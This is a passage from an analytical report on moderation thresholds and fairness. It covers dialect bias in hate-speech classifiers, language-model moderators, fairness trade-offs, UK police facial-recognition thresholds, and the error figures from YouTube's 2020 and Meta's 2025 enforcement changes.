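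A post from this group is also less likely to break the rules than another user's post with the same score. If the group's violating posts still centre on 3, a score of exactly 2.5 means about a 3% chance of a violation, compared with about 9% for everyone else. The platform is therefore treating a miss as 10 times as bad as a false positive for most users and about 30 times as bad for this group. In effect, it treats wrongly removing a group member's post as a third as serious as wrongly removing anyone else's, although nobody chose that weighting.

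### Where the differences come from

The best-known evidence concerns African American English, a dialect in which some words that outsiders find offensive are ordinary among friends. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues reported in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that models trained on widely used sets of labelled tweets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect as offensive as they were other tweets. The bias came partly from the training labels. Labellers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them it was probably in African American English.

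In the same year, Thomas Davidson, Debasmita Bhattacharya and Ingmar Weber trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found that the classifiers flagged tweets in African American English substantially more often than other tweets. A higher flag rate doesn't prove a higher error rate, and both teams used software to guess the dialect from the wording. But the labelling experiment shows how bias could arise unintentionally. The classifiers are outdated, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current systems.

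Reclaimed slurs and counter-speech cause similar mistakes. A gay man may use a slur about himself, and a woman may quote a threat to show what somebody sent her. A classifier that doesn't consider who is speaking, or why, will probably flag both posts because they contain the words of a violation. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), a paper by a team at Facebook, describes how a classifier built at Jigsaw, a Google unit, rated harmless comments as toxic because they contained words such as "gay" or "muslim". Jigsaw added neutral sentences with those words to the training data, and the classifier improved overall.

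Scarce data can have the same effect even when no words are misleading. Bakalar and colleagues write that IBM's software for classifying the gender of faces performed poorly on dark-skinned women. IBM reportedly reduced its error rate for them almost tenfold by training on more representative images. Classifiers for smaller languages have a similar problem, since there may be few labelled examples to train on and few people qualified to label more.

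A system can also learn the wrong target. In another of the paper's examples, a healthcare algorithm used patients' predicted costs as a proxy for how ill they were. Black patients tended to incur lower costs than equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. A moderation classifier trained to predict which posts users will report could go wrong similarly if hostile users report one group's innocent posts in bulk. Training it on more such reports would only reinforce the error.

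### Language models as moderators

A large language model that can follow an instruction to allow reclaimed slurs may still apply a policy unequally across groups. In *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025), Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes tested seven systems, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Perspective API. They generated more than 1.3 million sentences by combining the names of 125 groups with the same sentence components. The systems gave markedly different hate-speech scores to identical sentences, and they disagreed more about some groups than others.

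The systems disagreed more about some of the 125 groups than others, so at least some systems must treat the groups differently. Artificial sentences are good for isolating the effect of a group's name, but they can't show how many real posts a platform would wrongly remove.

*Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, which Fahim Faisal, Md Mushfiqur Rahman and Antonios Anastasopoulos first released in late 2024, examined dialects more broadly. The researchers used translation and automated rewriting to produce text in 60 varieties from 10 clusters of related languages, and had three language models rate its toxicity. The ratings changed with the dialect, but they matched human ratings even less closely than they matched each other across dialects, so a platform that fixed only the dialect problem would still have a poor moderator.

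Hu gives two examples from the Safety-Flag benchmark that show how one group can suffer from both kinds of error. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged a harmless statement in which someone disclosed something about themselves. OLMo-2-7B, which flags much less, passed a statement that excluded a group without using a slur. A stricter setting may catch more abuse of a minority while silencing more of its members, so an engineer can't decide which way to move the threshold just by aiming to protect the group.

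Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are fair, because two models trained on similar text could easily make the same mistakes about a dialect. Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 benchmark items, and their labels agreed with a kappa of 0.92. Human labellers agreed far less on the harder material in the Twitter study. To check for shared mistakes, a platform needs labels from people who speak the dialect.

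### Abuse left up in poorly served languages

Groups can also bear more than their share of misses. If violating posts in a small language score 2 on average instead of 3, a threshold of 2.5 catches 31% of them, compared with 69% in other languages. Speakers of that language then see more than twice as much of the abuse aimed at them. If the language accounts for 2% of all violations, the platform's overall recall falls by less than one percentage point, so people who watch only the average probably won't notice.

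The consultancy BSR, which Meta had commissioned to investigate its moderation during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021, reported in 2022 that Meta had removed too much innocent content in Arabic and left up too much violating content in Hebrew. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but did not add one for Hebrew until later. Arabic speakers therefore faced more wrongful removals, and people targeted by hostile Hebrew posts had less protection.

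Separate random samples for each language would reveal such gaps. The DSA requires a breakdown only for official EU languages, so it leaves out Arabic, and people who can't use an appeal form in their own language will file few appeals to learn from. Even with separate samples, part of any measured difference between languages may come from the labels, because labellers in the Twitter study agreed much less in some languages than in others.

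### Why all the rates can't be equal

Even a platform with the same precision and recall for two groups will have unequal false positive rates if one group breaks the rule more often. This follows from the definitions. Correct removals make up πR of all posts, and with precision P there are (1 − P)/P wrong removals for each correct one. Dividing the wrong removals by the share of posts that are innocent gives

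false positive rate = π/(1 − π) × (1 − P)/P × R

With a precision of 90% and a recall of 70% in both groups, a million posts from each would give these results:

| | Prevalence of 1% | Prevalence of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Correct removals | 7,000 | 14,000 |
| Wrong removals | 778 | 1,556 |
| Innocent posts | 990,000 | 980,000 |
| False positive rate | 0.08% | 0.16% |

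A post that breaks no rules is twice as likely to be removed if it comes from the group with more violations. To lower that group's false positive rate to 0.08% while keeping precision at 90%, the platform would have to let recall for that group fall to about 35%.

Alexandra Chouldechova published this identity in 2017, during a dispute about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The program's developer replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Both claims could be true because the two groups had different recorded reoffending rates.

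Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores, without any threshold. Let a be the average score of a group's violating posts and b the average score of its innocent ones. If the scores are calibrated within the group, its average score equals its prevalence:

π = πa + (1 − π)b, which rearranges to π/(1 − π) = b/(1 − a)

When the share of posts that are violations differs between two groups, an imperfect classifier can't be calibrated in both groups and also give their innocent posts the same average score and their violations the same average score. Only a perfect classifier, which gives every violation a score of 1 and every innocent post a score of 0, can meet all three conditions.

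These results don't justify every gap. If precision and recall are equal across groups, the false positive rates can differ only as much as the groups' odds of a violation do. In the example at the start of this section, prevalence and recall were the same for everyone, yet one group's false positive rate was 3.7 times as high. The platform could reduce a gap like this, which came from a difference in precision between that group (13%) and everyone else (36%).

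Measured prevalence may be biased as well. If labellers mistake a group's ordinary speech for abuse, the group will appear to break the rules more often, and its higher false positive rate will seem mathematically unavoidable. A platform should therefore check its labels before it uses the impossibility results to defend unequal error rates.

### Facebook's case for equal standards

Since the rates can't all be equal, Bakalar and colleagues propose comparing the standard of evidence a system applies to each group. In their example, which uses invented figures, a doctor is deciding which patients should have chemotherapy. A missed cancer is four times as bad as unnecessary treatment, so the doctor treats anyone whose risk exceeds 20%. The doctor misses 22% of cancers in women and 43% in men, because more of the men with cancer belong to low-risk categories.

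Treating the next category of men would catch two more cancers but give 10 men chemotherapy they don't need. At a ratio of four to one, that does more harm than good, and it wouldn't help any woman. Bakalar and colleagues conclude that if each kind of error is equally bad whoever suffers it, the probability at which the system acts, which they call the implied threshold, should be the same for every group.

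To estimate the share of violations among posts at the threshold, the team labels posts that score close to it. A simple average of the labels would be too low, because violations are rare and most posts in that range score toward its lower end. The team instead fits a straight line through the labels, giving more weight to posts nearest the threshold, and uses the line's value at the threshold. If the result is 9% for one group and 3% for another, the system is stricter with the second group's posts. About 1,000 labels per group would be enough to detect a difference that large.

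Unlike a false positive rate, this measure doesn't improve just because a group posts more birthday greetings. Bakalar and colleagues add that a requirement for equal miss rates would be easy to exploit. Bad actors could lower their group's miss rate by flooding a platform with blatant harassment that the system would catch. The platform would then have to be more lenient with the group's other posts to keep the rates equal.

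The case for a shared standard of evidence is weak where it assumes that errors are equally bad for everyone. Wrongful strikes add up, so another false positive does more harm to someone who already has four strikes because of their dialect. Bakalar and colleagues accept that different harms can justify different thresholds, but they want policymakers to make that choice openly. Some innocent people may still object that they face a higher risk of being wrongly flagged because of what others in their group do, and a shared standard doesn't answer that objection.

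### Auditing the people who label posts

The implied threshold is only as reliable as the labels it is based on, so the same paper describes an audit of labellers. Experts in the policy judge a sample of posts that labellers have already judged, and the team treats the experts' answers as correct. It then calculates the labellers' false positive rate and miss rate for posts from each group.

Comparing those rates directly would bring back the problem of easy posts. The team instead uses signal detection theory to work out how strict the labellers are. It treats a labeller like a classifier, with the usual two bell curves and a personal threshold t. With Φ for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point,

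false positive rate = 1 − Φ(t) and miss rate = Φ(t − d′)

The two observed rates therefore determine t and d′. Adding the prevalence π among the labelled posts gives the cost ratio that the labellers' decisions imply:

cost ratio = (1 − π)/π × exp(d′²/2 − t × d′)

The next table applies the method to three invented sets of posts.

| Posts | Prevalence | False positive rate | Miss rate | d′ | Implied cost ratio | Labellers act above |
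|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 5% | 20% | 2.5 | 1.5 | 40% |
| Group B | 20% | 10% | 10% | 2.6 | 4.0 | 20% |
| Group C | 40% | 10% | 10% | 2.6 | 1.5 | 40% |

Labellers distinguish violations from innocent posts about equally well in all three groups, but they remove Group B's posts on much weaker evidence than Group A's. They require as much evidence to remove Group C's posts as Group A's, yet Group C has the same error rates as Group B because more of its posts are violations. An auditor who looked only at error rates would wrongly accuse the labellers of being harsh on Group C.

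A low d′ is harder to interpret. The group's posts may be difficult to judge, or the labellers may rush through them because they care less about getting them right. The calculation also fails if the evidence doesn't follow two bell curves, for example because many posts are ambiguous. If the experts share the labellers' misunderstanding of a dialect, the audit won't reveal the resulting errors.

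The paper explains the method but gives no audit results for any group, so outsiders can't tell whether Facebook's labellers passed. It also says the company sometimes lacked the data to check certain groups. Platforms may know a user's age and gender, but they rarely collect race, religion or sexual orientation.

### Choosing a remedy

The table compares five options for the group whose innocent posts score half a standard deviation too high. Each row covers a million of the group's posts. In the last column, one miss counts as much as 10 wrong removals.

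| Option | False positive rate | Recall | Wrong removals | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the shared threshold of 2.50 | 2.3% | 69% | 22,600 | 38,100 |
| Act at the same probability as for other users (2.95) | 0.72% | 52% | 7,200 | 31,100 |
| Match other users' false positive rate (3.00) | 0.62% | 50% | 6,200 | 31,200 |
| Act above 2.95 and have people review scores of 2.50–2.95 | 0.80% | 67% | 8,000 | 24,200 |
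| Improve the classifier until it works equally well for the group | 0.62% | 69% | 6,200 | 21,600 |

A single threshold on the raw score is easy to defend in public because it is simple and treats identical scores the same way. In this example, though, it is the worst option for the group. A single threshold is much fairer if the platform first calibrates the scores separately for each group, as in the second row.

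Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro made the standard case for equal error rates in 2016. Their criterion, equalised odds, requires every group to have the same false positive rate and the same recall, and they showed how to approach it by setting a separate threshold for each group. The criterion is morally appealing because innocent people face the same risk whichever group they belong to. But the example classifier separates this group's posts less well, so no threshold gives the group both a false positive rate of 0.62% and a recall of 69%. The platform could equalise both rates only by making worse decisions about everyone else.

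Raising the threshold for a group's posts also leaves up more violations, and the victims often belong to the same group. In the third row, the platform misses about 960 more violations than under the shared threshold but prevents more than 16,000 wrongful removals, which is a good trade here. If the group's higher false positive rate had come only from higher prevalence, equalising the rates would have meant accepting more abuse from that group than the platform accepts from others.

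Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, a threshold that depends on race could be challenged, and so could a shared threshold with very unequal results. The Act generally forbids treating someone less favourably because of their race, even when doing so is useful. It also restricts neutral practices that disadvantage an ethnic group, unless they are a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cut-off scores for different races in employment tests. That ban doesn't cover moderation, but it shows how suspicious lawmakers can be of such adjustments.

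A platform would also need to know or guess each author's race, and EU law restricts the use of data about ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. Separate thresholds for each language are much easier to justify, because the platform can see the language in the post and doesn't need to classify the person. Platforms should use them routinely wherever a score of 0.8 means different things in different languages.

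Review is the quickest way to limit the harm while engineers improve the classifier. In the example, it takes about 16,300 reviews per million posts and recovers most of the violations that a higher threshold would miss, assuming reviewers confirm 90% of violations and wrongly confirm 5% of innocent posts. Reviewers who don't know the dialect may do much worse. A platform can direct review at a category of content, such as posts containing a reclaimed slur, without recording who belongs to which group.

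Better data is the best remedy when it works, because it reduces wrongful removals without missing more abuse. It raises fewer legal objections than separate thresholds, though collecting speech from a vulnerable group still requires care over privacy. It also takes time, and the platform has to choose one of the other options until the new classifier is ready.

### Police face searches in the UK

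British police had to make that choice with software that compares a picture of an unknown person with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The software lists faces whose similarity score exceeds a threshold. If the person isn't in the database, everyone on the list is a false match, and one of them could become a suspect.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software with pictures of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 police photographs, with equal numbers from each combination of sex and three ethnic groups. The table shows how often the software found the right person when they were in the database, and how often it returned a false match when they weren't.

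| Threshold | Right person found: Black / white people | False match: Black / white women | False match: everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 86.9% / 91.3% | 0% / 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 96.8% / 96.9% | 1.2% / 0% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.2% / 98.7% | 9.9% / 0.1% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% / 99.1% | 38.5% / 3.2% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% / 99.7% | 71.6% / 14.9% | 32.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. The exact ratios between groups are uncertain because there were few false matches for white people and the test included only 60 Black women. The true rate for Black women at this threshold could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 15%. Even so, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between white people and the other two groups.

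A threshold of 0.90 eliminated false matches for everyone in the test, but it created a smaller gap in missed matches, with the software missing more Black people than white people. A threshold of 0.85 looks like a good compromise. It found 97.4% of the people in the database, only 1.6 percentage points fewer than at 0.80, and the laboratory did not find the remaining ethnic differences in false matches statistically significant. However, the test photographs were mostly clear, and police often search with much worse images.

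*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month. Council documents show that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches returning a possible match from 56% to 14%.

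That fall doesn't show how many correct identifications police lost. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review* found that only 81 of 4,006 searches (2%) led to a confirmed match or a useful lead. Those searches covered two databases, one of them for child abuse images, so the figure isn't directly comparable, but it suggests that many possible matches lead nowhere. Poor images lower the scores of true matches too, so police probably lost some real leads under the strict threshold. To judge the reversal, they would need to compare, for each ethnic group, the correct identifications they regained with the false matches they added.

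The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police were using. However, the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test states that the operational setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, that rate implies a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the racial gap is large. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias more than a year after police chiefs did, and called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

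In its defence, the Home Office says that a trained operator and an investigator check every possible match and look for other evidence. This second check is difficult because the software has searched millions of faces for the closest lookalikes. In November 2026, police inspectors reported that some investigators didn't know they needed further evidence before acting on a match. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the findings, which include a few cases where officers relied too heavily on the software. The inspectors also found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

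Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people police have questioned because of a false match. According to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), the inspectors found that police don't always log their searches, which makes the lack of reported arrests less reassuring. The inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. That is far above the 14% under the strict threshold, so police have probably not gone back to that threshold.

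In December 2025, the Home Office said it had bought a replacement algorithm that could run at settings with no significant demographic differences, and planned to test it in early 2026. Its *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises legislation and an independent body that can enforce standards. Police already disclose some thresholds for live facial recognition, which scans people in public places. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police both use 0.64, and that South Wales officers must give a full rationale before lowering it. Scores from different algorithms aren't comparable, but given these disclosures, it's hard to see why the threshold for the national database should remain secret.

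## Changing the threshold in service and judging the result

British police chiefs raised the threshold for face searches, then reversed the change a month later after forces complained about losing leads. Almost any change will produce complaints, so an institution should test a new threshold before it affects anyone and decide in advance which results would lead it to restore the old one.

### Replaying old decisions and running the new setting silently

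The easiest test is a replay, in which engineers take the scores that the classifier gave to past posts and work out what the system would have done at the new threshold. Suppose the platform with 10 million posts a day, a prevalence of 0.5% and a d′ of 3 were to raise its threshold from 2.50 to 3.00. The replay would show about 57,900 fewer removals a day. Labellers need to check only a sample of the posts that the system would no longer remove, because both thresholds treat every other post the same way.

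If labellers check 1,000 of them, they should find about 165 violations. The change would then spare about 48,400 innocent posts a day and leave up about 9,600 more violations, or roughly five innocent posts for each violation. It is worth making only if a miss is less than about five times as bad as a wrong removal. Allowing for sampling error, that break-even ratio is between 4.3 and 6.0, which is precise enough for most decisions. A platform that considers a miss 10 times as bad as a wrong removal should stay at 2.50, and one that considers it 4 times as bad should make the change.

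A replay should use posts that nobody used to choose the new threshold, or the results will look too good. It can't show how many people would have seen a post that the platform removed within minutes if it had stayed up. A lower threshold is harder to replay than a higher one because the extra posts it would catch stayed up at the time. Those posts may never have been reviewed, and their authors may since have deleted them.

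The next step is to run the new setting on live posts in shadow mode, where the old setting still makes every decision and the system records what the new one would have done. This mainly catches differences between stored data and the live service. If the replay predicted 57,900 fewer removals a day and the shadow run shows only 20,000 fewer, something is wrong. The live system may be scoring posts before their images have loaded, for example. A shadow run matters even more for a new classifier, because scores from different models aren't comparable.

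### Releasing the change to a random share of users

Neither test shows how people react to the new threshold. To measure that, the platform has to apply it to a small random group, such as 1% of users, and compare them with everyone else. Choosing users at random is usually better than choosing posts, because otherwise the same person could lose one post and keep an identical one. But people outside the group can still see what the chosen users write. If the new threshold leaves up more harassment, some of the victims will be in the comparison group, and the difference between the groups will look too small. Randomising whole communities avoids much of this problem but makes the results noisier.

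A trial is an inefficient way to count misses. Labellers would have to check about 35,000 random posts from each group, compared with 1,000 for the replay, to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase in visible violations in the example. The trial is more useful for measuring appeals, user reports and whether violators start to post more.

Before the trial starts, the team should write down what it will measure, how long the trial will last, who will decide, and which results would reverse the change. The team can derive the main limit from the cost ratio. With a ratio of 4, the higher threshold does more harm than good once violations exceed 20% of the additional posts it leaves up. Severe violations need a separate and much stricter limit, because a few credible death threats would hardly change that percentage.

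Fixing the length of the trial matters because a team that keeps checking will eventually see an alarming result by chance. If it tests the accumulated data every day for 10 days at the usual 5% significance level, a change that has no effect will still produce a false alarm about 19% of the time. The team can use stricter daily limits to catch emergencies and leave the main judgement until the end. After a full release, it should keep a small random group on the old threshold for several months. If a war or an election changes what people post, it will affect both groups, so the platform can still measure the threshold's effect.

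Platforms publish little about how they change thresholds or judge the results. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes testing each model in several phases, comparing its decisions with those of Meta's most experienced reviewers, and deploying it only when it consistently does better than current methods. Meta also says it monitors every model after release. The announcement omits the accuracy benchmarks and the results that would make Meta withdraw a model. It is also unclear whether a model counts as better if it makes fewer mistakes of one kind but more of the other.

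### Faults, drift and adaptation

Even a well-tested threshold can start to produce different errors. The next table shows how three common problems would affect the example platform at its original threshold of 2.50.

| | Removals a day | Precision | Violating share of visible posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 96,400 | 36% | 0.16% |
| Violations double | 130,600 | 53% | 0.31% |
| Violators learn to score half a standard deviation lower | 86,800 | 29% | 0.25% |
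| A software fault doubles wrong removals | 158,100 | 22% | 0.16% |

A surge in violations and a fault both increase removals, so the number of removals alone can't show which has happened. A surge justifies a slightly lower threshold, while a fault needs fixing. Adaptation is the easiest problem to mistake for success, because when people switch to code words or put their insults in images, removals fall and nobody complains about losing a post. Only a random sample of the posts that stayed up would show that more abuse was getting through. The best remedy for adaptation is usually to retrain the classifier.

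Faults can do a lot of damage before they appear in a quarterly report. Meta says a bug more than doubled its false positives for "a very brief period" in the last quarter of 2025. Its counts for the previous quarter imply about 573,000 mistaken removals a day. If that number doubled for three days, the bug would have caused about 1.7 million extra mistakes but reduced the quarter's precision by only about 0.3 percentage points. Platforms therefore need alarms on hourly or daily removals under each rule. The alarms should also go off when removals fall sharply, as Facebook's removals of organised hate did in early 2025 because of a different bug, since people rarely complain about a system that has stopped working.

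### YouTube's choice in 2020

In the second quarter of 2020, YouTube changed its balance of errors without time for a careful trial, because the COVID-19 pandemic had kept many of its reviewers away from work. According to MyJoyOnline, YouTube could either limit enforcement to what its remaining reviewers could handle or let its software remove more videos on its own. It chose to rely on the software and acknowledged that this meant "potential over-enforcement" (Tubefilter, 2020). YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) reported more removals that quarter than in any previous one.

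| | First quarter of 2020 | Second quarter of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | more than 11 million |
| Removals appealed | 166,000 | about 320,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

The counts of appeals and reinstatements come from Creator Handbook, except for the number of appeals in the second quarter. Creator Handbook gives 350,000, but the table uses 320,000 because Neowin reports that half of the appeals succeeded. The lower number also fits Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020), which reports that users appealed less than 3% of removals.

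An overturn rate is usually a poor guide to accuracy, but this comparison is more informative than most because users appealed almost the same share of removals in both quarters. More frequent appeals therefore probably don't explain why reinstatements rose from about 0.7% of removals to about 1.4%. The most likely explanation is that a larger share of removals were wrong, as YouTube had expected. However, YouTube also put more resources into appeals, and reviewers may have become more lenient.

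YouTube accepted the lowest accuracy where it thought misses would do the most harm. Removals for violent extremism and some child safety violations more than tripled. YouTube also reduced the harm from each mistake by not issuing strikes for videos that no person had reviewed, so a wrong removal didn't bring a creator closer to losing the account. That is a sensible way to lower a threshold in an emergency. But these figures don't show how many more violations the software caught than it would have at a more cautious setting, so nobody outside YouTube can judge whether the extra catches justified the extra mistakes.

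### Meta's change in January 2025

Meta moved in the opposite direction in January 2025. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had been censoring too much. That view rested on an estimate, given in Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), that one or two of every 10 removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. Meta was removing millions of pieces of content a day at the time, not counting its action against large spam attacks, which the estimate also excludes.

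Meta kept using automatic detection for illegal content and severe violations. For less severe violations, it began to rely more on users to report a problem first, though it still kept teenagers from seeing content such as bullying. It switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, gave other classifiers more information, raised thresholds, and sometimes required several layers of review before removing content.

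The table follows the results that Meta reported, using violent and graphic content on Facebook as the example because its prevalence changed the most.

| Quarter | Mistaken removals | Violent content, share of Facebook views | Meta's main explanation for the change in prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 10–20% of removals may have been wrong | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | US mistakes down by half | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
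| Q2 2025 | US mistakes down by more than 75% since the start | higher than in Q1 | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | Precision above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% | Reviewer training and labelling |
| Q4 2025 | Steady apart from the bug | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted automatic detection |
| Q2 2026 | Precision about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

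Meta says it greatly reduced mistakes while prevalence stayed about the same in most areas. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the first fall in mistakes "startling" and thought the new approach showed promise. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose only from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter of 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in March.

But the quarterly comparisons hide a large cumulative change. Violent content roughly tripled in 18 months, from about 0.065% of Facebook views to about 0.205%, and Meta gave several different explanations during that time. In one of them, in *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta said that its changes to reduce mistakes had made violent content more common on Facebook, and that it had then taken steps to limit the increase.

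Much of the threefold rise may still come from changes in labelling. The biggest jump came in the third quarter of 2025, when Meta changed how reviewers worked. Better labelling had also raised the measured prevalence of violent content in 2024, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024). Meta also cited labelling changes when nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11% at the end of 2025. Meta could measure how much of each rise came from labelling by having reviewers label one sample under both the old and the new instructions.

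### Fewer mistakes or fewer removals

A platform that removes half as much content at the same precision will make half as many mistakes, even if its judgement hasn't improved. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) reports that Facebook's spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million in the first quarter of 2025. Its removals for hateful content fell to 3.4 million, the lowest since 2018. Meta didn't explain how it calculated its 50% reduction in mistakes, so fewer removals could account for much of it, although the removal counts are global and the 50% covers only the United States.

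The precision figures are better evidence. The estimated share of removals that were wrong fell from 10–20% in the December 2024 estimate to 8–9% in later ones, but these may not be comparable, because the first left out large spam attacks and Meta hasn't said whether the later ones do. On Instagram, the share fell from as much as 13% in the third quarter of 2025 to about 8% in mid-2026, a substantial improvement if the method stayed the same. On Facebook, it hardly changed over that period.

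In January 2025, Meta also began allowing some statements about immigrants and LGBTQ people that it had previously forbidden, which makes the figures from before and after the change harder to compare. Suppose a platform used to remove 1,000 insults a day under a rule that reviewers found hard to apply, and 300 of those removals were wrong. If it drops the rule, it makes 300 fewer mistakes a day without judging any post more accurately. The 700 posts a day that broke the old rule also no longer count toward its prevalence figures, even though people can now see them.

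SMEX (2025), a digital rights organisation in Beirut, makes this strong argument about changed definitions. Prevalence figures don't depend on what Meta's systems flag, though, so SMEX is wrong to argue that prevalence looks low because those systems now detect fewer violations. Social Media Today infers from a 20% drop in Meta's proactive detection of bullying that users are seeing more of it. Some drop was inevitable because Meta had deliberately shifted from detection to user reports, and the drop alone doesn't show how many more people saw bullying.

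At the time, the EFF, an American digital rights group, welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging caused many mistakes, but objected that Meta was loosening its rules selectively, in particular to allow more anti-LGBTQ speech.

Two other features of the prevalence figures could hide an increase in harm. Meta reported the early falls in mistakes for the United States, but its prevalence figures appear to cover each platform worldwide. If Americans account for a tenth of views and the prevalence of bullying doubled for them alone, the global figure would rise only from 0.065% to about 0.072%. Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* also says that the bullying figure counts only cases that reviewers can recognise without knowing more of the context, so it leaves out subtler harassment.

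### Threats against members of Congress

An outside study found a much larger increase in abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, analysed nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after the change. According to KSL's *Violent threats against lawmakers surged after Meta eased content moderation, report finds*, abusive comments rose from about 24,000 to 78,000 and violent threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, reports that hateful comments quadrupled.

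The centre used language models to label the comments, and Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that a manual check found the models about 79% accurate. If this means that 79% of the flagged comments were really abusive, labelling errors can't explain the whole increase, because abusive comments would still have risen about 2.4-fold even if every error fell in the later period.

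It is harder to show that Meta's change caused the rise. A new president also took office in January 2025, and people may have written more comments about members of Congress, or angrier ones. The same analysis of a platform that hadn't changed its moderation would have helped separate these causes. The new rules may also now allow some of the hateful comments, but they still prohibit threats of violence, so the increase in threats is more worrying.

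These results don't necessarily contradict Meta's. Comments about 100 politicians are a tiny share of what people see on Facebook, so abuse of those politicians could triple without visibly changing the overall prevalence of harmful content on the platform. The evidence suggests that Meta made fewer wrongful removals and that some harmful content became more common as a result. It isn't good enough to estimate how many extra misses Meta accepted for each wrongful removal it avoided. Meta could have measured that by keeping a random group of American users on the old settings.

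### When the classifier itself improves

You also can't tell from a count of mistakes whether the threshold became stricter or the classifier improved. The table shows the example platform again, with a better classifier (d′ = 3.5).

| | Wrong removals a day | Misses a day |
|---|---|---|
| Present classifier, threshold of 2.50 | 61,800 | 15,400 |
| Present classifier, threshold of 3.00 | 13,400 | 25,000 |
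| Better classifier, threshold of 3.00 | 13,400 | 15,400 |
| Better classifier, threshold of 2.50 | 61,800 | 7,900 |

In the second and third rows, the platform could truthfully announce that it had cut wrongful removals by 78%. Only the count of misses shows that the second row also lets more violations through. Meta's reported fall of more than 75% in the United States could fit either row, or a mix of both. The last row shows that a platform can also use the whole improvement to catch more violations, so somebody still has to choose a threshold after the classifier gets better.

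Meta's early results with large language models are more informative because they cover both errors. In March 2026, Meta said that systems built to detect adult sexual solicitation had caught more than twice as much violating content as human reviewers, while reducing the rate of mistakes by over 60%. Moving a threshold along one ROC curve can't reduce both errors at once. But because the comparison was with people, it doesn't show how much better the new systems are than Meta's existing classifiers. Its other examples are weaker. Meta says one system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, but not how many honest messages it blocked.

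Meta reports that nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% of Facebook views at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement. Precision on Facebook was about 91% at the time, so the fall doesn't seem to have come from removing far more innocent posts. But Meta had said that its next reports would start using AI to measure prevalence, so part of the fall could come from the new method, unless Meta checked that it gives the same results as the old one.

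In Meta's later tests, which averaged over more kinds of content, the AI's gains over human reviewers were smaller. It made 13% fewer mistakes and found 10% more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises Guardian interviews in which some employees described a much worse system. They said the AI often misses nuance, particularly outside English, and removes posts it shouldn't. Both accounts could be true, since an average can hide poor results in smaller languages. Separate error rates for each language would show where each account is accurate.

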